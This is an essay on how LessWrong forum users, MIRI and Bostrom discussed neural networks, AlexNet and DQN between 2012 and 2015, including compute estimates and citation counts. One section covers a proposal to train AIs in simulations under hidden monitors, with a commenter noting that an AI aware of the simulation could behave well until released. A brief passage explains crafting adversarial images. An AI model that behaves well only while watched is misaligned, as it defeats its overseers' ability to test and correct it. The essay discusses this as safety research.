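Much of the thread was about whether Google should listen to MIRI. A sceptic compared MIRI to a team of early nuclear engineers who warn that any reactor will explode like a bomb, when this is true only of their own design. The other teams' reactors can't explode that way because they slow down as they heat up. It was reasonable to suspect that MIRI's warnings applied only to the kind of AI it studied, since it was then writing about agents that prove theorems. But the analogy works only if DeepMind's systems have some property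 that keeps them safe as they become more capable, and the sceptic did not name one.

A second thread, *Huffington Post article on DeepMind requested AI ethics*, was about the ethics board that Google had reportedly agreed to set up. One user had asked Legg for an interview and, when Legg declined, posted the five questions he had wanted to ask. They covered AI risk, the board, MIRI's views and whether Google would build an AGI, but not how DeepMind's programs worked. MIRI focused on similar topics in its February newsletter, which called the purchase the previous month's big AI news and then discussed the ethics board and how seriously Legg took the risks.

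### What it would cost to repeat evolution

In September 2014 Katja Grace started a weekly reading group on *Superintelligence*. Her notes for the first week, *Superintelligence Reading Group*, linked to a demonstration of a neural network recognising images. Readers were more interested in Bostrom's fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl as a helper before they know how to tame one. One argued that the sparrows could learn to control owls only by experimenting on young ones, just as nobody could study zoology without animals. Another replied that people research quantum computing without quantum computers, and that Alan Turing learned a lot about computers before any existed. Neither asked whether researchers could already learn about controlling AI by experimenting on programs like DQN.

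LessWrong users began discussing neural networks seriously two weeks later, in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. Bostrom had estimated that producing human-level intelligence by simulating evolution would take between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOPS-years. A FLOPS-year is the number of operations a computer performs in a year at one arithmetic operation per second, or about 3 × 10⁷.

A comment, apparently by Paul Christiano, compared this with what people could afford. If success were worth $500 billion, that money would buy something like 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year. At 10¹⁶ operations per second each, they would supply 10²⁰ FLOPS-years. That is 10 to 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) too little, and 35 years of better hardware would make up only about five of them.

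But the commenter thought Bostrom's figure might be much too high, partly because backpropagation measures the effect of every parameter in a single trial, while evolution tests whether a mutation helps by trying it on a living organism.

The two-weight network from the start of this report has weights of 2 and 3, an input of 1, a target of 5 and a squared error of 1. One way to measure each weight's effect on the error is to change that weight slightly and run the network again. Raising the first weight to 2.001 gives an error of (6.003 − 5)², or about 1.006, so the error grows at a rate of about 6 per unit of that weight. Raising the second weight to 3.001 instead gives an error of about 1.004, a rate of about 4. This method takes a separate run for each weight, whereas backpropagation gave the same 6 and 4 in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs.

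Backpropagation saves no computation in a network with only two weights. AlexNet had 60 million, so testing each one separately would take 60 million extra runs of the network for every adjustment. Backpropagation takes about as much computation as three runs, a 20-million-fold reduction. The saving grows in proportion to the number of weights and reaches nearly ten orders of magnitude for ten billion of them.

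The commenter suggested two further savings. A carefully designed environment might measure an organism's fitness in an hour, which would save about five orders of magnitude, and better-chosen mutations might save "a few" more. If "a few" means three, the costs in FLOPS-years are:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's cost | 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |
| After backpropagation saves ten orders | 10²⁰ | 10³⁰ |
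| After faster fitness tests save five | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| After better mutations save three | 10¹² | 10²² |

Backpropagation alone would bring the low estimate down to a feasible 10²⁰. The high estimate would still be 100 times above what is feasible after all three reductions. The reductions may also overlap, because gradient descent makes no random mutations, so better mutations wouldn't help it. Backpropagation also needs a measure of success that changes smoothly with each parameter, but an organism either survives or dies.

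The commenter thought there was a more than 1% chance that the project would be feasible straight away, given enough motivation and a clean theory of evolution, and called this "quite a frightening prospect". One reader replied that brute-force search had not previously seemed a relevant route to AI but now did. Another complained that Bostrom's estimate covers only the neurons and leaves out the environment that tests them, which usually takes the most computation. This reader also doubted that computing power was the main obstacle, since nobody knew which tasks would favour general intelligence over a set of specialised tricks. This is a good objection, because reducing the computation a search needs doesn't help people who don't know what to select for.

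Another user worried that the comment was dangerous because it publicized a risky project that might be cheap and that few people were studying. Someone pointed out in reply that evolutionary computing already had its own conferences, so silence would only remove people who cared about safety from the discussion. Nobody in the exchange proposed the simpler project of training a very large network by backpropagation, without evolution.

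### Would anyone have invented neural networks without brains?

In a March 2015 open thread, a user asked whether anyone would have invented neural networks if nobody had studied neurons. The user could think of no other successful method that stacked many small components in layers, and few cases where people had independently invented a neural network under another name. If the idea was hard to find, AI researchers had learned something important from biology.

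One user's reply drew on a 2007 talk by Yann LeCun about the mathematics of training. In logistic regression the error is shaped like a single bowl, so a program that keeps stepping downhill reaches the bottom. A deep network's error has many dips and flat areas, and no theorem guaranteed that training would not get stuck in one. This did happen, and many researchers switched to methods with a guarantee. The user guessed that if brains had not shown that layered networks can work, people would still have tried them but would have given up on them more completely.

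A sceptic answered that artificial neurons barely resemble real ones, and that support vector machines were the natural choice for anyone with plenty of labelled data. The first user pointed out that ImageNet is a large set of labelled data, and asked what support vector machines had achieved in the past decade that compared with neural networks' results. Another user noted that training time for a support vector machine can grow with the cube of the number of examples, so ten times as many pictures could take 1,000 times as long.

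The first user also wrongly credited neural networks with turning Google Translate from hysterically bad to remarkably good, and another user thought the switch to neural networks had come in 2012. Google did not switch until 2016, so the improvement both users had noticed came from older statistical methods.

### Sotala on shared concepts

Kaj Sotala, by then a research associate at MIRI, used results from neural networks to argue that one part of the safety problem might be easier than people feared. He began with a paper for a workshop on AI and ethics, which MIRI announced on its blog. An AI may have to act on fuzzy concepts, such as well-being, that nobody can define formally. Sotala reviewed evidence that the human brain forms its concepts using a fairly small set of rules, and suggested that an AI with similar rules could learn similar concepts.

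Readers of *My new paper: Concept learning for safe autonomous AI* liked the idea, and one wrote "I could hug you". Another objected that the abstract listed having a body, evolutionary leftovers and social concepts as "complications", and said these were central to the problem. Sotala agreed to change the word.

Sotala (2015) went further in *Concept Safety*, a series that began on 14 April, proposing that there may be one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, which any good learner will tend to find. An AI might then arrive at human concepts even if it worked quite differently from a brain. Sotala cited an experiment in which researchers recorded people's brain activity as they read the names of tools and dwellings or looked at drawings of them. For each of the 12 participants, the researchers trained a program on the other participants' word recordings, then used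 it to sort that person's responses to the drawings into tools and dwellings. The program succeeded reliably for 8 of the 12.

Sotala took the idea of word embeddings from deep learning. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space where words with related meanings lie close together. Researchers had recently trained networks to place pictures in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lands near the word "dog". Such a network uses one representation for both pictures and words, roughly as a person's concept of a dog covers both.

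In the discussion of the idea, Sotala responded to a list of tests for a good representation. The representation should work on new data and in new domains, and invisible changes to a picture should not disrupt it. The fourth test, "canonicality", is whether the system performs worse when its features are mixed together. Suppose a network describes animals by size and furriness. The sum and difference of those numbers contain the same information, but neither is a human concept. If the network does equally well with the mixed pair, then nothing in its training favored the human pair. Sotala replied that he did not claim existing networks passed all the tests, only that word embeddings were moving in the right direction.

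The first post has 45 comments and 51 karma, the site's score from readers' votes. Jacob Cannell wrote the top-rated reply, and he seems to be the user who wished for more posts on what deep learning meant for AI safety. Sotala's four-post series treats concepts as tools for achieving values, which is the subject of the 19 April post. This view makes the hopeful hypothesis less secure, because an AI with different values would have reason to form different concepts even from the same data.

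### Cannell's universal learning machine

In an open thread that June, one user gave reasons to think that deep learning would last longer than earlier waves of enthusiasm about AI. Google's networks were reproducing quirks of the human visual cortex, and the new methods could use far more computing power than the old ones. This user still called deep networks "only part of the puzzle". Another user asked why a good imitation of the visual cortex should lead to AGI. Someone answered that the whole brain might use a single learning algorithm, in which case a method that works for vision should work for many other tasks.

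Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, posted the same month, developed this idea at length. He contrasted it with "evolved modularity", the theory that the mind is a collection of specialised programs that evolved for jobs such as recognising faces and choosing mates. He traced that theory to the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and wrote that Yudkowsky's founding essays for LessWrong relied heavily on it. Cannell thought evolution had instead supplied a general learning method, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that the brain learned the rest.

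One of his arguments is that the genome is too small to specify every connection in a human brain, though it could do so for a brain of 1,000 neurons. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so even a genome devoted entirely to wiring would have only one bit for every 16,000 or so connections. Evolution must therefore have used short, general instructions. This is a strong argument against specifying the wiring point by point, but one critic noted that short instructions can still build complicated organs.

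Cannell's main evidence came from brain areas that had taken on new functions. In 2000, researchers reported rerouting nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as normal. Some blind people have learned to find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes mainly in the visual cortex.

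Cannell took deep learning as further support. The same simple training methods had produced networks that recognised images, transcribed speech and played Atari games, and researchers had supplied little more than a compact design and a few settings. He wrote that this proved simple designs with general learning were a path to AGI, "and perhaps the only viable path". "Proved" was too strong, since researchers had trained a separate network for each task and nobody had yet combined them in one general system.

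Combining them requires something to control the connections between the brain's modules, and Cannell thought the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, did this. With N modules, there are N² possible connections to switch on or off. In his crudest model, the controller needs (N²)² connections of its own, or 100 million for 100 modules. He thought this was about the limit for such a simple design, and expected the brain to use far fewer.

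### Objections to the essay

Many readers praised the essay, and one asked why it was not in Main, given its votes. The most persistent critic, apparently a user called V_V, thought Cannell had not dealt with the evidence for modules in the brain. The same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and even across species. Damage to one region can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces, and a newborn horse can run within hours. If you train an artificial network several times from different random weights, its units end up with different functions each time. The critic thought a brain that learned everything should vary in the same way.

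Cannell replied that the visual cortex does vision because signals from the eyes reach it first, and that long connections add delay, so every function has a best location. He granted that the brainstem contains innate circuits for movement, and noted that people often recover from strokes by relearning. These answers explain much of the regularity in where functions are located, but they don't explain as well why some people never recover from strokes.

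Another reader pointed out that the ferret and echolocation studies all replace one sense with another, and asked whether anyone had seen the cortex take on a drastically different job, such as motor cortex processing sensory signals. Cannell could not name a case. His evidence therefore fits a compromise in which sensory regions are largely interchangeable but the brain as a whole is not uniform. Several readers preferred such a compromise, and Cannell agreed that the brain was "certainly not a pure" universal learner.

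V_V was also wary of using deep learning as evidence about brains because, he said, people claim that every fashionable AI technique is how the brain works. He added that networks need far more data than people do. One of his examples was DQN, DeepMind's Atari player, which needed days of continuous play to score well. Cannell called that "superhuman learning speed". V_V replied that people learn faster if you count hours of play. Cannell disagreed. He said the program became partly superhuman by the third day of its life, and he doubted any child could match a professional tester within a few days. V_V was right about hours of play, since DeepMind trained DQN on about 38 days of play for each game, while the professional tester practised for about two hours. But as Cannell said, a human player already has years of practice at seeing and moving.

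Readers also discussed pictures that fool networks. One explained that you can make them by taking random noise and adjusting it slightly, pixel by pixel, in whichever direction makes the network more confident that it sees a baseball. Cannell suspected that this worked because networks always give the same answer to the same picture, and that adding randomness might prevent it. Later research did not support this, because an attacker can average over many random answers.

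### Education in a virtual world

Cannell's conclusions about AI risk were very different from MIRI's. He argued that if a mind is mostly software learned from data, an AGI that learns from human data by similar methods should turn out fairly similar to a human. The natural way to control it would be to control its training. He estimated that 99.999% of the adult mind comes from culture, but didn't show how he got the figure.

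Cannell proposed raising AIs in virtual worlds, starting with low-tech ones that contain no computers. Designs that behaved well would move on to more advanced worlds and finally to the real one. He said the AIs must not know they are in a simulation, and hidden monitors would record their thoughts in searchable logs. He accepted that people would still have to work out how to teach values, and suggested studying how humans acquire them.

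One commenter asked how anyone could tell from a neural network's logs whether it knew it was in a simulation. Cannell's plan depends on the answer, because an AI that knew could behave well until its release. Muehlhauser's worry about opaque systems therefore applies fully to it. Another reader observed that people have wondered whether they live in a simulation without anybody telling them, so an AI might too.

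A further comment pointed out that the essay also mixes two kinds of learning. When a patch of cortex learns to see from the signals it receives, a teacher cannot override what it learns. Training data might therefore shape an AI's abilities without giving its makers much control over its values. Cannell himself wrote that the genome specifies the brain's reward circuits, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that in the end the data is "all that matters".

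In a related discussion, a user suggested that a general learner with too simple a reward system would become something like a sociopath. The counterargument was that civilisation survives human sociopaths, and that developers could test AIs in simulations and avoid copying the bad ones. The point about human sociopaths is weak, because none of them is vastly more capable than everyone else. Another user noticed that machine learning researchers dismissed MIRI's story of an AI programmed to make paperclips, on the grounds that nobody would program a goal directly. This user proposed a paper showing that the danger remains for a deep-learning-style AI, which has to grow and be taught.

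Cannell also thought AGI could be surprisingly close. A single graphics card could already train a network with 10 billion connections. One reader divided the brain's roughly 150 trillion connections by 10 billion and got 15,000 cards. The reader asked why Cannell had earlier said 1,000, and how many more cards researchers would need for trial and error. Cannell replied that the brain relies on wide, shallow circuits because neurons are slow, and that fast chips could do the same work with smaller, deeper circuits.

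Years later, Cannell called the success of large AI systems such as GPT-4 the greatest validation of his essay. He estimated that training such a system took about 10²⁵ operations. That is about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS-years, one three-hundredth of what the reading group comment had treated as affordable. However, language models avoid much of evolution's work by learning from text people have written.

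## How often these texts mention AlexNet and DQN

Neither Bostrom's *Superintelligence* nor any of the MIRI papers and essays graded below cites AlexNet or DQN. By June 2015, LessWrong users were using both results in their arguments. Counting words is a crude way to compare such different texts, but it helps show whether a writer left out neural networks in particular or practical methods in general, and whether a result is missing because the writer finished before it existed.

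### Eight search terms and four grades

A search for "AlexNet" would miss most early references, because Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did not use that name in their 2012 paper. A writer in 2013 would more likely have cited Krizhevsky or mentioned the ImageNet contest. Someone writing about DQN would probably have cited Mnih, or mentioned Atari or DeepMind. Those five words are the search terms for the two results. Three more terms, "neural net", "connectionis" and "deep learning", cover the field as a whole. The first two are shortened so that a search also finds "neural networks" and "connectionist".

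A text is graded "absent" if none of the terms appears in it, including its reference list. "Named in passing" means the writer mentioned neural networks without explaining them, and "described" means the writer explained what they are or do. "Used in an argument" means a conclusion depends partly on them. Each text gets the highest grade that applies to any part of it.

| Text | Date | Neural networks | AlexNet or DQN |
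|---|---|---|---|
| "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" | drafted 2011, published June 2014 | used in an argument | too early for both |
| "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" | preprint March 2012 | used in an argument | too early for both |
| "Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems" | August 2013 | used in an argument | AlexNet absent, too early for DQN |
| *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | used in an argument | neither cited |
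| "Corrigibility" | October 2014 | absent | absent |
| MIRI's technical research agenda | December 2014 | absent | absent |
| "The Value Learning Problem" | January 2015 | absent | absent |
| LessWrong: repost of "Logical or Connectionist AI?" | October 2012 | named in passing | AlexNet absent, too early for DQN |
| LessWrong: "Google may be trying to take over the world" | January 2014 | no grade | DeepMind named |
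| LessWrong: "Huffington Post article on DeepMind requested AI ethics" | early 2014 | no grade | DeepMind named |
| LessWrong: "Superintelligence Reading Group" | September 2014 | named in passing | no grade |
| LessWrong: "Superintelligence Reading Group 3" | September 2014 | used in an argument | no grade |
| LessWrong: open thread | March 2015 | used in an argument | ImageNet used in an argument |
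| LessWrong: "Concept Safety" | April 2015 | used in an argument | no grade |
| LessWrong: "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine" | June 2015 | used in an argument | Atari result used in an argument |

The eight LessWrong threads were chosen because they deal with AI or neural networks, so they cannot show how often the whole site discussed deep learning. For threads with many comments, the table records mentions but not absences, since any comment could contain the missing word. Nobody commented on the October 2012 repost, so the table can safely mark a word "absent" there.

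Six other texts have no row because grading a text "absent" requires a complete search of it and its references, and no such search supports a grade for these six. They are "How We're Predicting AI" (2012), its 2014 sequel, and four works from 2013: the tiling agents draft, "When Will AI Be Created?", "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" and "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains". The gap is serious because the last three are forecasts from the year after AlexNet's win.

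### Where the mentions fall

MIRI's August 2013 essay on transparency uses "neural net" ten times and "deep learning" three times. Seven of the ten uses of "neural net" are in quotations from other writers, the oldest from 1996. The essay contains none of the five words counted as references to AlexNet or DQN. The DQN preprint did not appear until four months later, but AlexNet had won the ImageNet competition ten months before the essay was published.

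In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, excluding endnotes, Bostrom used "neural net" fifteen times and "connectionism" once, but never "deep learning". One use of "neural net" refers to the interests of the scientists who met at Dartmouth in 1956. The other fourteen are all on pages 9 to 11 of the paperback. The remaining fourteen pages of the chapter, which include the entire survey of what AI could do, don't use the term. Bostrom wrote that neural networks were still important in machine learning, but he discussed them as part of the field's history.

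The bibliography of the 2014 edition also lists no work by Krizhevsky or Mnih, and no title in it contains "deep learning", "ImageNet", "Atari" or "DeepMind". "Neural networks" appears only in the title of a 1994 book by Paul Werbos on the origins of backpropagation, and "connectionist" only in the title of a 1982 article. Apart from general textbooks and models of the brain, the newest neural network research in the bibliography is Gerry Tesauro's 1995 article on his backgammon program.

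The textbooks are a partial exception. Bostrom cited at least one that covers deep learning, Kevin Murphy's *Machine Learning* (2012), though the citation alone doesn't show this. In his transparency essay, Muehlhauser quoted the book's account of deep learning as a recent trend.

### Other methods in the same texts

If these writers had avoided practical methods altogether, the lack of recent neural network results would be little evidence of their view of neural networks. We can check this by searching the same two texts for other approaches. The last column of this table counts the pages listed for each term in the index of the 2014 edition of *Superintelligence*, including every page in a range.

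| Term | Transparency essay | *Superintelligence*, chapter 1 | Pages in the book's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "neural net" | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| "connectionis" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "deep learning" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, Krizhevsky, Atari, DeepMind, Mnih | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "genetic algorithm" | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| "Bayesian network" | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| "whole brain emulation" | 1 | 0 | 42 |
| AIXI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Muehlhauser and Bostrom both mentioned neural networks much more often than genetic algorithms or Bayesian networks. Muehlhauser referred to Bayesian networks only seven times, even counting his three uses of "Bayes net". Both writers named specific methods, including neural networks, but left out the latest results.

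Across the book, however, the index lists almost four times as many pages for whole brain emulation as for neural networks. This is largely because Bostrom treated emulation as a separate route to superintelligence and returned to it in his chapter on strategy.

Index pages are a rougher measure than word counts. The index lists genetic algorithms on seven pages of chapter 1 and neural networks on five, even though the chapter mentions neural networks three times as often. A page range in the index can also include pages where the term never appears. The lead of genetic algorithms over neural networks, 15 pages to 11, is therefore too small to be strong evidence, but the gap between 42 and 11 pages is harder to attribute to this imprecision.

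AIXI needs separate treatment because nobody could build it. The book's index has no entry for it. Two months after the book came out, though, Bostrom used AIXI in an article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, as his example of code that would be superintelligent if a computer could run it. The article also discusses genetic algorithms and whole brain emulation.

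MIRI's technical papers show a clearer preference in their choice of examples. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda discussed AIXI at length, as a precise model whose faults they could analyse. As a warning about testing, it also described a genetic algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillator but instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio. Since they used this practical learning method as an example, a rule against naming methods does not explain why they left out neural networks. A more likely reason is that they wanted a theory that did not depend on any particular design.

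### Removing the texts that came too early

Publication dates can make an omission look worse than it was, because a text may have been written before the result it omits. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter on ethics appeared six months after the DQN preprint, but they had drafted it by 2011. Similarly, Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper was already under peer review when Muehlhauser announced it in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, and the preprint came out later, by the end of March 2012.

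Work on a paper can continue after the date on its draft. In the printed chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) give their affiliation as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a name the institute only took on 30 January 2013, so someone was probably still correcting the chapter more than three months after AlexNet's win. MIRI's copy of the forecasting paper by Armstrong and Sotala also has the new name on its cover, with a note that the version "contains minor changes", but the text still refers to the Singularity Institute. Updating an affiliation is much less work than adding new research, so it is fair to judge both papers by their 2012 drafts.

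*Superintelligence* is different, because Bostrom kept adding to its bibliography long after AlexNet. The latest date he gives for consulting a web page is 29 October 2013, just over a year after the contest, and three days earlier he had looked up an article on the strength of a backgammon program. The bibliography also includes a large computer model of the brain that *Science* published in November 2012, and at least five articles from 2013 on genetics and human reproduction. He therefore had time to cite AlexNet. DQN's preprint came out about seven weeks after the last date he gives, so it is reasonable to count the book as too early for DQN. Two entries are dated 2014, but he could have known about both earlier, since one is his own article and journals often release articles before the issue appears.

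With these dates, the results for the seven MIRI and Oxford texts in the table are:

| Texts counted | Number | Mention neural networks | Cite AlexNet | Cite DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Finished after AlexNet's win | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Finished after the DQN preprint | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the correction, some texts can no longer be expected to cite particular results, but neural networks are no more prominent. The share of texts that mention them falls from four in seven to two in five, and then to none in three. Counted by publication date instead, five texts came after the DQN preprint, and two of them mention neural networks.

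This is weak evidence that interest in neural networks was declining, because there are only seven texts. One more essay from 2014 that discussed neural networks would change the last row from none in three to one in four. The kind of writing also changed, from essays, a survey of the evidence and a book for general readers to technical papers in the three latest texts. The correction does show that drafting dates cannot explain why MIRI's three latest papers leave out neural networks, or why Bostrom did not cite AlexNet.

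### What a search can miss

Some references contain none of the search terms. A search for "neural net" would miss the TD-Gammon entry in Bostrom's table of game-playing programs, because he did not mention that the program used a neural network. It would also miss Soares and Fallenstein's remark about systems that learn to identify cats, because they named no method.

The problem also affects the rival terms. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a plan for building AI describes whole brain emulation without using the phrase. In it, someone scans a human brain and simulates the scan on a computer. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the example in 2014.

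It is also a mistake to count matches that have little to do with the subject. In the article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that the brain is a neural network, which is a statement about brains rather than programs. The two LessWrong threads from early 2014 mention DeepMind because Google had bought it. Counting them as mentions of DQN would wrongly suggest that people on LessWrong were discussing the Atari result within weeks.

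A mention also doesn't show that a writer engaged with a subject. Muehlhauser's essay uses the phrase "deep learning" three times but says only that the method is popular, opaque and inspired by the brain. Bostrom's chapter explains hidden layers and backpropagation, though it never uses the phrase.

Leaving out AlexNet and DQN doesn't show ignorance of the neural network revival. In October 2013, more than a year before MIRI released its agenda, Steinhardt told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, who led MIRI, that neural networks were the hottest thing around. A paper about proofs or utility functions may also not need to name a learning method.

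### How the groups compare

Bostrom and the MIRI essayists used neural networks to illustrate general points, such as that useful methods can be hard to inspect or that AI can borrow ideas from the brain. They could make these points with older sources because the points did not depend on how well networks performed in 2012 or 2013. The LessWrong users of 2015 were arguing about how well neural networks worked, so they needed recent results.

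The earliest argument in the table that draws on ImageNet, the contest AlexNet won, is in the open thread of March 2015, about two years and five months after the win. A user cited ImageNet when questioning whether support vector machines had achieved anything comparable to neural networks. The earliest argument that draws on DQN is in Cannell's essay of June 2015, a year and a half after the preprint. A wider search of LessWrong comments could only shorten these delays.
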